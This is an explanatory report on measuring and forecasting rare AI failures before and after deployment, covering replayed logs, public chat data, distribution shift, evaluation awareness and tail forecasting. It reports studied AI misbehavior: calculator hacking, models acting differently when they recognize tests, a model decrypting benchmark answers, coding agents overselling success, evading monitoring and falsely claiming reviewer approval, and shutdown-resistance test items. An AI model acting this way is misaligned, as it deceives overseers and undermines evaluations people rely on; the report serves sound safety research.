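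Replaying logged conversations can reveal a behavior that nobody thought to test for and that a set of past failures wouldn't contain, because the audit examines the new model's replies. Williams and colleagues applied their audit to a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have caught calculator hacking before the real release. GPT-5 didn't need to have shown this behavior in the original conversations, which only had to contain the sort of everyday request that triggers it in GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking was also easy to find, since it had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in OpenAI's results. Williams and colleagues describe this as limited evidence, because it concerns a single, fairly common behavior that they already knew about.

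The team also audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kinds of misbehavior. To get a bound from this, they assumed that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. They then split the usual 5 percent chance of error evenly among the ten, giving each 0.5 percent. A behavior that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 conversations would appear 20 times in the sample on average, with a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team could therefore rule out new kinds at or above that rate. The rule of three would give a bound about seven times lower, but only if the audit never missed a case.

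Another way to judge an audit is to count the kinds of failure it found only once. The Good–Turing estimate divides that count by the sample size to approximate the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. If an audit of 100,000 replies found five kinds exactly once each, the chance that the next reply would show a new kind would be about five in 100,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses this estimate as a baseline on logged coding sessions. A language model identified the main failure in each session and grouped failures that the same fix would prevent, producing 538 categories. The estimate depends on how finely failures are grouped, because splitting categories creates more that occur only once. The study fixed its categories before running the statistics.

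Finding a behavior was easier than estimating its rate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, mostly because the simulated setup didn't match the live product. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have given a figure too low by a factor of only 3.2. A developer who trusted the simulation would have expected the rate to fall from 11.0 to 1.7, but it roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

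OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. If that simulation produced only about one-twentieth of the real rate, as the GPT-5.4 simulation did, the upper bound on the real rate would be about 20 times higher than the sample size suggests. The true factor is probably smaller, because OpenAI has fixed what it believes was the main mismatch.

### Public conversations as a substitute

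Only the developer can replay recent private conversations, so regulators, academics and rival companies have to find other data. WildChat is the largest public source that OpenAI has tried. It holds about a million conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from users who agreed to have them published without names in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final reply. The failure rates in the rewritten replies differed from the real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In their tests, an outside assessor using WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often in a category would have been right 63.9 percent of the time, which is better than chance.

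Some estimates miss by much more than the average. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the experiment to five OpenAI models and found that 95 percent of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Such estimates can separate common failures from rare ones, but a developer couldn't use them to confirm that a rate had doubled. They can also reveal behavior specific to one model. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on the WildChat conversations at a rate similar to its rate in real use, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written all the earlier replies.

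Outsiders also can't usually see a model's raw reasoning, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test on the misalignment categories with the reasoning hidden from the grader. The average error rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115). Sheahan and Carroll tested more models and found a rise from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. Without the reasoning, a grader has trouble distinguishing a model that hides its uncertainty from one that is simply wrong.

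Unlike private logs, public conversations let anyone test every company's models on the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

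That is surprising, since most WildChat conversations are short and mundane, and 3 percent contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary conversations may help predict how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as poor judgment about when to refuse, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about serious misbehavior. They don't know which is right. They also note that an OpenAI grader may score other OpenAI models too high, though a second OpenAI grader produced nearly the same ranking.

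Another approach is to ask users for feedback along with their transcripts. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collected conversations from a community of volunteers, who rated each one and wrote a note on how it had turned out. Reviewers found failures in 45 of 194 conversations. They could recognize most of these only by reading the user's note with the transcript, because a reply can look fine and still miss what the person was trying to do. The sample is far too small to estimate how often rare failures occur, but it suggests that graders who read only logs, including OpenAI's, will undercount failures that depend on what the user wanted.

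WildChat's greatest weakness is its lack of agentic work. Six of the misalignment categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, are closely tied to tasks that involve using tools over many steps. By one measure, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the rest. Private logs can fill part of this gap. By September 2026, OpenAI was comparing models on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools.

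## What happens when deployment differs from the sample?

The traffic a new model receives will differ from past logged conversations. Statisticians call this difference *distribution shift*. A confidence bound covers only the distribution the assessor sampled, so it may not hold for the new traffic.

The way people use a model changes for ordinary reasons. A developer may sell the model to new customers or build it into a new product. If the pharmacy offered its assistant to hospitals, nurses would ask about intravenous doses. A new tool, such as access to email, puts new kinds of text into the context. Traffic also changes with the school year and the news, so a drug recall could bring a week of questions that hardly anyone asked before. Williams and colleagues add that a privacy update can change which conversations a developer may sample, so the sample can shift even if people keep using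 the model in the same way.

Releasing a new model causes some of the difference between the sample and deployment. People who find that the model handles long tasks well will give it longer ones, and may check its work less. When a developer blocks one kind of prompt, attackers try others. The old model's logs can't contain these reactions to the new model.

### How much can the failure rate rise?

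Suppose the model stays the same and only the traffic changes, from the sampled distribution D to a new distribution D′. Each context c keeps its elicitation probability p(c), so the failure rate goes from R = Σ D(c) × p(c) to R′ = Σ D′(c) × p(c). If no context becomes more than B times as common, each term in the sum grows at most B-fold, and so does the total:

**R′ ≤ B × R**

An assessor may instead know only how much traffic has moved. The *total variation distance*, d = ½ Σ |D′(c) − D(c)|, is the share of traffic that would have to switch contexts to turn D into D′. At worst, all of that traffic leaves contexts where the model never fails and arrives in contexts where it always fails, so:

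**R′ ≤ R + d**

These limits give very different bounds for rare failures. A million clean runs put the failure rate below about 3 in a million. If no context becomes more than ten times as common, the bound rises to 30 in a million. If the assessor knows only that 1 percent of traffic has moved, the bound rises to 10,003 in a million, and 10,000 of that comes from the moved traffic. To keep the bound below 6 in a million, the assessor would have to show that no more than 3 messages in a million had moved.

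A shift of 1 percent can raise the failure rate by nearly 1 percentage point. In the pharmacy example, the faulty dosage table moved about 1 percent of messages from context A to context E, which became 1,000 times as common. Multiplying the launch rate by 1,000 gives a limit of 2.9 percent, and adding d to the launch rate gives a limit of 1.00 percent. The actual rate was 0.98 percent, close to the second limit, because the assistant nearly always fails in context E.

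Assessors rarely know B or d. If even one context is entirely new, no finite B exists. Assessors also can't compare frequencies context by context, since almost every long conversation is unique. They can group conversations by topic, but a dangerous kind of question may become more common within a topic while that topic's share of traffic stays the same. They can also train a program to tell new traffic from old. The share of new messages it labels "new", minus the share of old messages it labels "new", can't exceed d. This difference is only a minimum for d, while calculating the bound requires a maximum.

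The two limits can be combined. If a share e of the new traffic comes from contexts that have become more than B times as common, the new rate is at most B × R + e. If R is 3 in a million, B is 10 and e is one in a million, the new rate is at most 31 in a million. A developer can keep e small by restricting the product, for instance by refusing file uploads until someone has tested the model on them.

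### Reweighting the old sample

If assessors know how the traffic has changed, they can correct the old sample instead of settling for a limit. The *density ratio* w(c) = D′(c)/D(c) is the factor by which a context has become more or less common. Each failure in the sample counts w times:

estimated new rate = (1/n) × Σ w(cᵢ) × fᵢ

Here fᵢ is 1 if the model failed in the i-th sampled context and 0 if it didn't. In a sample of a million launch messages from the pharmacy, about ten would come from context E, and the model would fail on nearly all of them. Weighting each by 1,000 gives about the right new rate. But the estimate depends on roughly ten messages, so it could easily be off by a third.

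Assessors usually estimate the ratios by training a classifier to tell old messages from new ones and converting its probabilities into weights. Before release there are no new messages, so a developer has to guess the ratios from the changes it expects, such as a doubling in student users.

Reweighting gives no information about contexts missing from the sample. If a sample of launch messages includes none from context E, no choice of weights can account for failures in E. If the sample contains no failures at all, the reweighted estimate is zero whatever the weights are.

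*Conformal methods* use past cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose a developer wants a filter to catch 99 percent of harmful replies. It collects 999 harmful replies and sets the threshold at their tenth-lowest risk score. The next harmful reply then has at most a 1 percent chance of scoring below the threshold. This guarantee assumes that the 999 replies and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A shift breaks that assumption. Weighted versions restore the guarantee if the developer knows the density ratios, but they again leave out unseen contexts. Other versions adjust the threshold after every error. They can control the long-run error rate under any shift, but they require errors to be reported quickly and don't guarantee the error rate in any particular week.

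*Distributionally robust bounds* give the highest failure rate under any distribution within a chosen distance of the sampled one. B × R and R + d are simple examples. The assessor has to choose the distance and can't tell from the old sample whether it is large enough.

### How much of OpenAI's forecast error came from changed traffic?

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues could separate the effect of changed traffic from flaws in the replay. Their forecast came from running GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations. They now also ran it on prefixes from its own conversations, in the same simulated setup, which splits the error into two factors:

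forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes ÷ real rate)

The first factor measures the error from changed prefixes, since only the conversations differ, while the second measures the error from an imperfect replay environment, since only the setup differs. The two errors can be in opposite directions and partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, and the environment alone must account for a factor of at least eight. The team suspects the main cause was that its software for sampling replies differed from the live product's.

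This result is encouraging, but the shift was fairly mild. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on January 31, 2026, the GPT-5.4 conversations began on March 12, and both came from the same product with the same exclusions. The much older WildChat conversations are a harder test, yet Sheahan and Carroll found that errors with them were only 1.86 times as large as with a model's own conversations. Results were by far the worst in the agentic categories. The passage of time seems to matter less than a change in what the model can do.

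Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to sudden, large changes in the actions available to a model. If the pharmacy began letting its assistant place orders, the existing logs would contain no conversation in which it had done so. They add that drawing more heavily from risky conversations wouldn't solve this, because the old prefixes might never trigger the new failure.

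### Tests that the model can recognize

Moving from real use to a test is also a distribution shift, and the model may detect it. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognize a test, or its reasoning that it is in one. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its failure rate will be lower in the test than in real use, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't correct this underestimate.

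Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways on transcripts from GPT-5.2. The alignment tests in the table check for scheming and reward hacking, and the capability tests cover coding, mathematics and research questions. The ranges show the lowest and highest results among the groups of tests.

| Share of transcripts in which | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
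|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.89–100% |
| The model's reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.20–26.80% | 0% |
| The model reasons about how it is overseen ("metagaming") | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87–76.03% | 0.84–29.06% |

The top row shows what GPT-5.2 can detect, but not whether it did so during the task. Its reasons were mostly obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms in real traffic came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

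The detector labeled at least 98.9 percent of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones, so the total variation distance d between the two distributions is at least 0.93. With d that large, R + d puts almost no limit on the failure rate in use. The detector couldn't usefully distinguish replayed traffic from real traffic, but this doesn't prove that their distance is small, because a detector looking specifically for signs of a replay might do better.

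The middle row shows that GPT-5.2 sometimes thought about being tested during the task. The high figure of 26.8 percent comes mainly from one sabotage test, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming transcripts and had a rate of 43.7 percent. Eight of the 15 scheming tests had no such cases. The bottom row is broader, because a model can think about how a grader will score its work without doubting that the task is real. Both rows count only thoughts that the model wrote down.

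Models don't always mention it when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of test contexts, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3 percent of cases, down from 11.0 percent. Judged by unprompted mentions alone, the newer model would seem less aware of being tested.

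Researchers have tried to detect unspoken awareness from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Checking such a detector requires knowing when the model recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. With a system prompt reminding it of this role, the model marked 99.7 percent of its answers to the MMLU exam and 14.8 percent of those to WildChat messages. None of the three kinds of detector the team tried, including ten simple classifiers called linear probes, could reliably predict the symbol. The researchers consider this an easy case because the model was relying on conspicuous cues.

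Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, had more success distinguishing tests from real conversations. Given a random test prompt and a random real conversation, the best probe for each of the six open models would pick out the test more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But each model stated no awareness of being tested in at least 93.9 percent of its answers, and the probe's score barely correlated with what the model wrote (the correlation was below 0.19 in every model). A probe can also separate two sets of prompts without showing that the model treats one of them as a test.

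### Does recognizing a test change behavior?

A model's recognition that it is being tested affects its failure rate only if it changes what the model does. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more, as expected if awareness had been reducing its misbehavior. But suppressing a feature for suspicious content may also make a model less wary of requests that really are suspicious, so the result is hard to interpret precisely.

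Changing the prompt is a simpler intervention. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a result for one model may not apply to its successor.

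In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and the direction of the change depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose incorrectly.

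*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) reports that compliance also depended on what the model thought a test was for. When Qwen3-32B reasoned that a user was testing its ability to follow instructions, its compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. To check whether these thoughts caused the difference, the researchers inserted them at the start of the model's reasoning, and 10 of 11 insertions moved compliance in the predicted direction. A model that mistakes a safety test for a skills test may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

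A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort capability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model identified the web-search benchmark it was being tested on and decrypted the answers.

Because even the direction of the effect varies in these results, assessors can't apply a standard correction for evaluation awareness and have to measure its effect for each model and type of test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, another forum user, cheema (2026), complains that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 doesn't do this. According to the card, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema argues that the card gives little or no indication of whether those choices made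 the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

A model can also act differently in tests when its reasoning never mentions being tested. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a particular coding style more often in tests than in deployment. They then resampled their main model's reasoning until a monitor found no sign of evaluation awareness, and a 7 percent gap in style remained. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 percent. Even a model that mistakes a test for deployment can act differently after release. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a realistic test in which a model designs a company's security systems. If customers then use the model for a different kind of security work, the test may mislead them.

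### Checking the forecast after release

Williams and colleagues checked their GPT-5.4 forecasts against conversations from 7 to 21 days after release. Their simulation predicted that the model would mention being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 2.2. A two-week check can't detect later shifts, so monitoring has to continue for as long as the model is in use. The graders also need separate checks. If the same grader scores the forecast and the real traffic, any failures it can't recognize will be missing from both, and the forecast will look accurate.

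Outsiders can do some of this work when users share their logs. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) of the research organization Transluce examined 8,600 coding sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce's own use. About 2 percent contained a severe case of an agent overselling its success, and about 2 percent contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. These rates are for the people who contributed sessions and may differ for other users.

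Continuous monitoring can make false alarms more likely. Suppose a developer tests whether the failure rate differs from its forecast, using a method with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. That figure applies to one planned look at the data. With ten evenly spaced looks at a growing sample, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent, and a developer who never stops looking will eventually get one. Repeated looks can also falsely reassure a developer who stops as soon as the results seem good.

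A *sequential test* allows for any number of looks. Say the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, and the developer wants to know if the real rate is twice that. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every reply:

- after a failure, multiply the score by 0.0002/0.0001 = 2
- after an acceptable reply, multiply it by 0.9998/0.9999, or about 0.9999

The developer raises the alarm if the score reaches 20. If the true rate never goes above the forecast, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks the score. If the rate has doubled, the alarm comes after fewer than 100,000 replies on average.

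The guarantee holds even when the rate varies from week to week, as long as it stays at or below the forecast. OpenAI's rates often varied a lot while a single model was in use, so a developer who wants to avoid frequent alarms should base the test on the highest rate it would tolerate rather than the average rate.

In the pharmacy example, a test based on the launch rate and started the day the faulty table spread would reach 20 after about five failures, or around 500 messages at the new failure rate. Monitoring would catch the problem quickly, but only after the assistant had recommended a dangerous dose to about five customers.

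## Can failures too rare to appear in a test be forecast?

A test too small to catch a rare failure can still contain near misses. Suppose a model refuses two requests, but its chance of answering harmfully was one in a billion for the first and one in a thousand for the second. The second came much closer to a failure, though both would be counted as refusals. Jones and colleagues use such probabilities to forecast how risky the riskiest prompts will be in a much larger sample.

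### From near misses to a forecast

Let p now stand for the elicitation probability of a single prompt. An assessor estimates p for every prompt in the test and converts it to an *elicitation score*, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, from −2.63 when p is one in a million to −2.22 when p is one in 10,000 and 0.37 when p is one half.

The assessor then takes the ten highest scores and estimates how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about one prompt in 1,000 should score as high as the top one, and about one in 100 as high as the tenth. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the assessor fits a straight line to these ten points:

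log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach the higher scores. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed:

**Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a**

The paper prints a minus sign before b in this formula, which is a slip, since it doesn't follow from the line above it.

On a straight line, every tenfold increase in n adds the same amount to the score and so divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. This tenfold increase divides −log p by 1.5, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 4.1, or a p of about 1.7 percent. An assessor who has never seen the failure would therefore expect one prompt in 100,000 to produce it at least 1.7 percent of the time.

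Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three shapes as the sample grows. If that shape is the Gumbel distribution, log S becomes nearly straight at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect this shape by analogy with the training of language models, where prediction error falls predictably as developers use more computing power. Drawing more prompts and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimization, so its results might improve in a similarly regular way. The analogy supports this expectation but doesn't prove it, and the theory doesn't establish whether a test of 1,000 prompts reaches far enough into the tail for the line to hold.

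The method also needs values of p that are far too small to estimate by counting failures. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing one fixed harmful sentence as the failure. They could then calculate p in a single pass through the model by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. This takes little compute but leaves out every other wording of the same answer. In some experiments, they used only the probability of a key word in the sentence, given the words before it. That gives higher values but assumes an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply. Sampling many replies comes closest to measuring what an assessor wants to know, but it takes the most compute. Angell and colleagues have since reduced the compute needed for such estimates, as have Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language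 Models*.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts drawn from the distribution. The forecast is Q(n), converted back to a probability.
- *Behavior frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50 percent. The assessor finds the n at which the line reaches the threshold, and the forecast is 1/n.
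- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Unlike the worst case over a stated set, worst-query risk depends on which prompts people are likely to send, and it grows with the number of prompts. In the example above, the line gives these forecasts:

| Prompts (n) | −log p | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
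|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | 73% |

With a million prompts, at least one failure is likely, even though the model would probably refuse the riskiest prompt. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. An attacker who keeps trying can almost certainly get the harmful answer, even if no single prompt produces it reliably. Behavior frequency would be very low in this example, because only about one prompt in 2.4 billion would have an elicitation probability above 50 percent.

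These forecasts are much more specific than a confidence bound. After 1,000 prompts with no failures, the rule of three allows for up to 300 failures in the next 100,000, whereas the line predicts an average of 0.13. Unlike the rule of three, however, the forecast has no stated confidence level and depends on an assumption about the shape of the tail, namely that the line continues.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

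The first set of tests concerned misuse. Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They removed prompts that contained the key word of the answer. Then they drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts, and compared the forecast with the true maximum.

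The baseline, called the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set and calculates the highest score to expect from it. The method is named for its assumption that −log p is log-normally distributed. Because it uses every prompt, its forecast for the few extreme prompts depends largely on the many ordinary ones.

The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time in the case that Jones and colleagues highlight, forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, against 2.4 for the baseline. An average of 1.7 implies that the 28 percent of forecasts outside a factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Some of these misses matter little, because the true probabilities went as low as 10⁻⁴⁰,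 and an error between two such tiny numbers would not change any decision.

For safety, underestimates are worse than overestimates. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34 percent of cases, and the log-normal baseline did so in 72 percent. The baseline did especially badly on behavior frequency, with an average error of 3.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.8 for the line. A modest underestimate of how risky the top prompts are becomes a huge underestimate of how many prompts cross a threshold. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude with the line and 2.5 with the baseline.

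A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku is more realistic because it doesn't require the model to produce a fixed sentence. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and counted the replies that contained the key word anywhere. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Reusing the highest probability in the test set gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3. The forecast was also correct in three-quarters of the cases that matter most to a developer, where the highest elicitation probability was below 50 percent in the test but above it in the larger sample.

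In a second set of tests, which had no attackers, Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as medicine, law and sales. Under each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. The elicitation probability was the model's probability of choosing that option. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability for a single question were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline, and were too low 24 percent of the time. The advantage shrank, with average errors of 14 and 18 points, when no system prompt in the test set had pushed the probability above 50 percent, which is when a developer would need a forecast. When the researchers combined ten questions into one measure of a trait, the two methods did about equally well. Multiple-choice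 answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

Forecasts can also help a red team decide whether to spend its budget on many attack prompts from a cheap model or a few from a better one. The right choice depends on how quickly each model's most effective prompt improves as the model writes more of them. Across 223 settings, choosing by forecast gave the right model 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79 percent when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

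All of these results come from prompts that a language model wrote on request. The larger sample was at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, because checking a forecast requires measuring the true answer. Going from 1,000 test prompts to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025 would mean extrapolating more than 2,000 times further. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at such scales, but they haven't tested it there. They also drew the test prompts and the larger sample from the same distribution, and unlike real attackers, the simulated ones didn't learn from the model's refusals.

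Even within the tested range, a forecast from ten points depends heavily on which prompts were in the test. In the worked example, changing the second measurement from 10 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000 would lower the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 1.7 percent to about 0.3 percent. Averaging forecasts from many test sets cut the average error in behavior frequency by about half, but a developer with one test set has only one forecast and so nothing to average. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic after release, when more data and more recent prompts would make the line more reliable.

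### Overprediction and the missing cluster

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors come from. They compare the forecast with the highest score that actually appears in the larger sample and split the difference into three terms:

forecast − actual = rank error + curvature error − missing-cluster gap

The remainder becomes negligible for some kinds of tail, but not for very heavy tails or for scores with a fixed upper limit.

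The *rank error* arises because nobody knows exactly how rare each test score is. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that about one prompt in 1,000 exceeds. That score's actual rarity varies from sample to sample and averages about one in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The error is much smaller for the scores just below it, so the fitted line usually rises too quickly and the forecast comes out too high. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the highest score forecast for 100 times as many prompts as the test will, on average, equal the highest score expected from 460 times as many.

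This bias probably explains much of why the forecasts in the original experiments were too low in only 34 and 24 percent of cases. The bias grows as the forecast extends further, as Jones and colleagues also noticed in their red-teaming experiment. An assessor can remove the average bias by assigning slightly different rarities to the ten scores. The random error remains, and its distribution is the same for every model once the errors are scaled to the spread of the model's scores.

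The *curvature error* depends on the model. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line at the far end of the tail, and too low if they rise faster.

The *missing-cluster gap* occurs when some rare kind of prompt is much riskier than the rest and the test happens to contain none of that kind. It can only make the forecast too low, because the ten highest test scores then come only from ordinary prompts. If the risky cluster makes up one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of missing it, while a million prompts in use would include about 100 examples.

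For the pharmacy assistant described earlier, this kind of forecast could be badly wrong. A sample of 5,000 launch messages would include about 50 questions about combining two medicines, each with an elicitation probability of 0.001. It would probably include no messages with the faulty dosage table, where the probability is 0.98. The ten highest test values would then all be 0.001, and an assessor who extended that trend would forecast a worst-query risk of 0.001 for any number of messages, although the true figure among a million messages would be 0.98. The rule of three would still give a correct bound on the average failure rate. With no failures in 5,000 messages, that bound is 0.06 percent, and the true rate at launch was 0.0029 percent.

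Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common prompts can predict the rare scores, however it extrapolates. A change in traffic makes this problem worse. They prove that, in a large enough sample, the highest risk scores from two distributions can differ by any amount even if the distributions are almost identical by standard statistical measures.

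Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on prompts from real people, using WildChat messages marked as toxic. The failure was a reply that begins with an offensive word, so they could read p directly from the model's probabilities for the first token. They tested 11 open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast was too low for all 11. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 others was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

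This reversal of the original pattern is a serious problem for the method. It probably occurred because Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for each misuse question from the same instructions, which made them more alike than real users' prompts. An offensive first word is a minor failure, and toxic messages are a small part of ordinary traffic, so the size of the error may not carry over to other failures. But developers can't count on the usual overprediction as a safety margin when prompts come from real users.

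### Training a model to fail predictably

If the shape of the model's tail makes the forecast inaccurate, a developer could change the model instead of the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum do this by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). At each step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" sample and a large "deployment" sample, forecast the highest scores in the large sample from the small one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. Ordinary safety training doesn't necessarily make the tail easier to forecast. If it lowers every score by the same factor, the tail keeps its shape, and a cluster that stood out before still does.

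A model can also become more predictable by failing more often. Schwarzer and Niekum trained a model without safeguards, always splitting the prompts the same way. The squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability on new prompts rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would make the model more predictable by raising a prompt's risk score.

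They tested it in two small experiments. In the first, a system prompt gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, a secret password and told it never to reveal it. Most user prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password, and 0.32 percent were much stronger attacks optimized by a program. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of the strong attacks, while a deployment sample of 891 usually contained at least one. The training cut the squared forecast error for new passwords about 60-fold, so the typical error fell nearly eightfold. Training the model simply to leak less cut the squared error less than sixfold, although both approaches made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely.

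The second experiment used a simple game in which a program moves through a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15 percent of the layouts were full of traps, so a test of 96 layouts usually had none, while a deployment sample of 1,920 had about three. The new training cut the squared error of the forecasts 14-fold, but training the program just to play better cut it 15-fold. The new training did better only after the researchers also applied a statistical correction to the forecasts, which raised its reduction to 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for training the program just to play better.

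On the toxic WildChat messages, the first attempts damaged the model so badly that it no longer gave usable replies. A version that kept the model as close as possible to its original behavior cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The models still answered ordinary questions normally.

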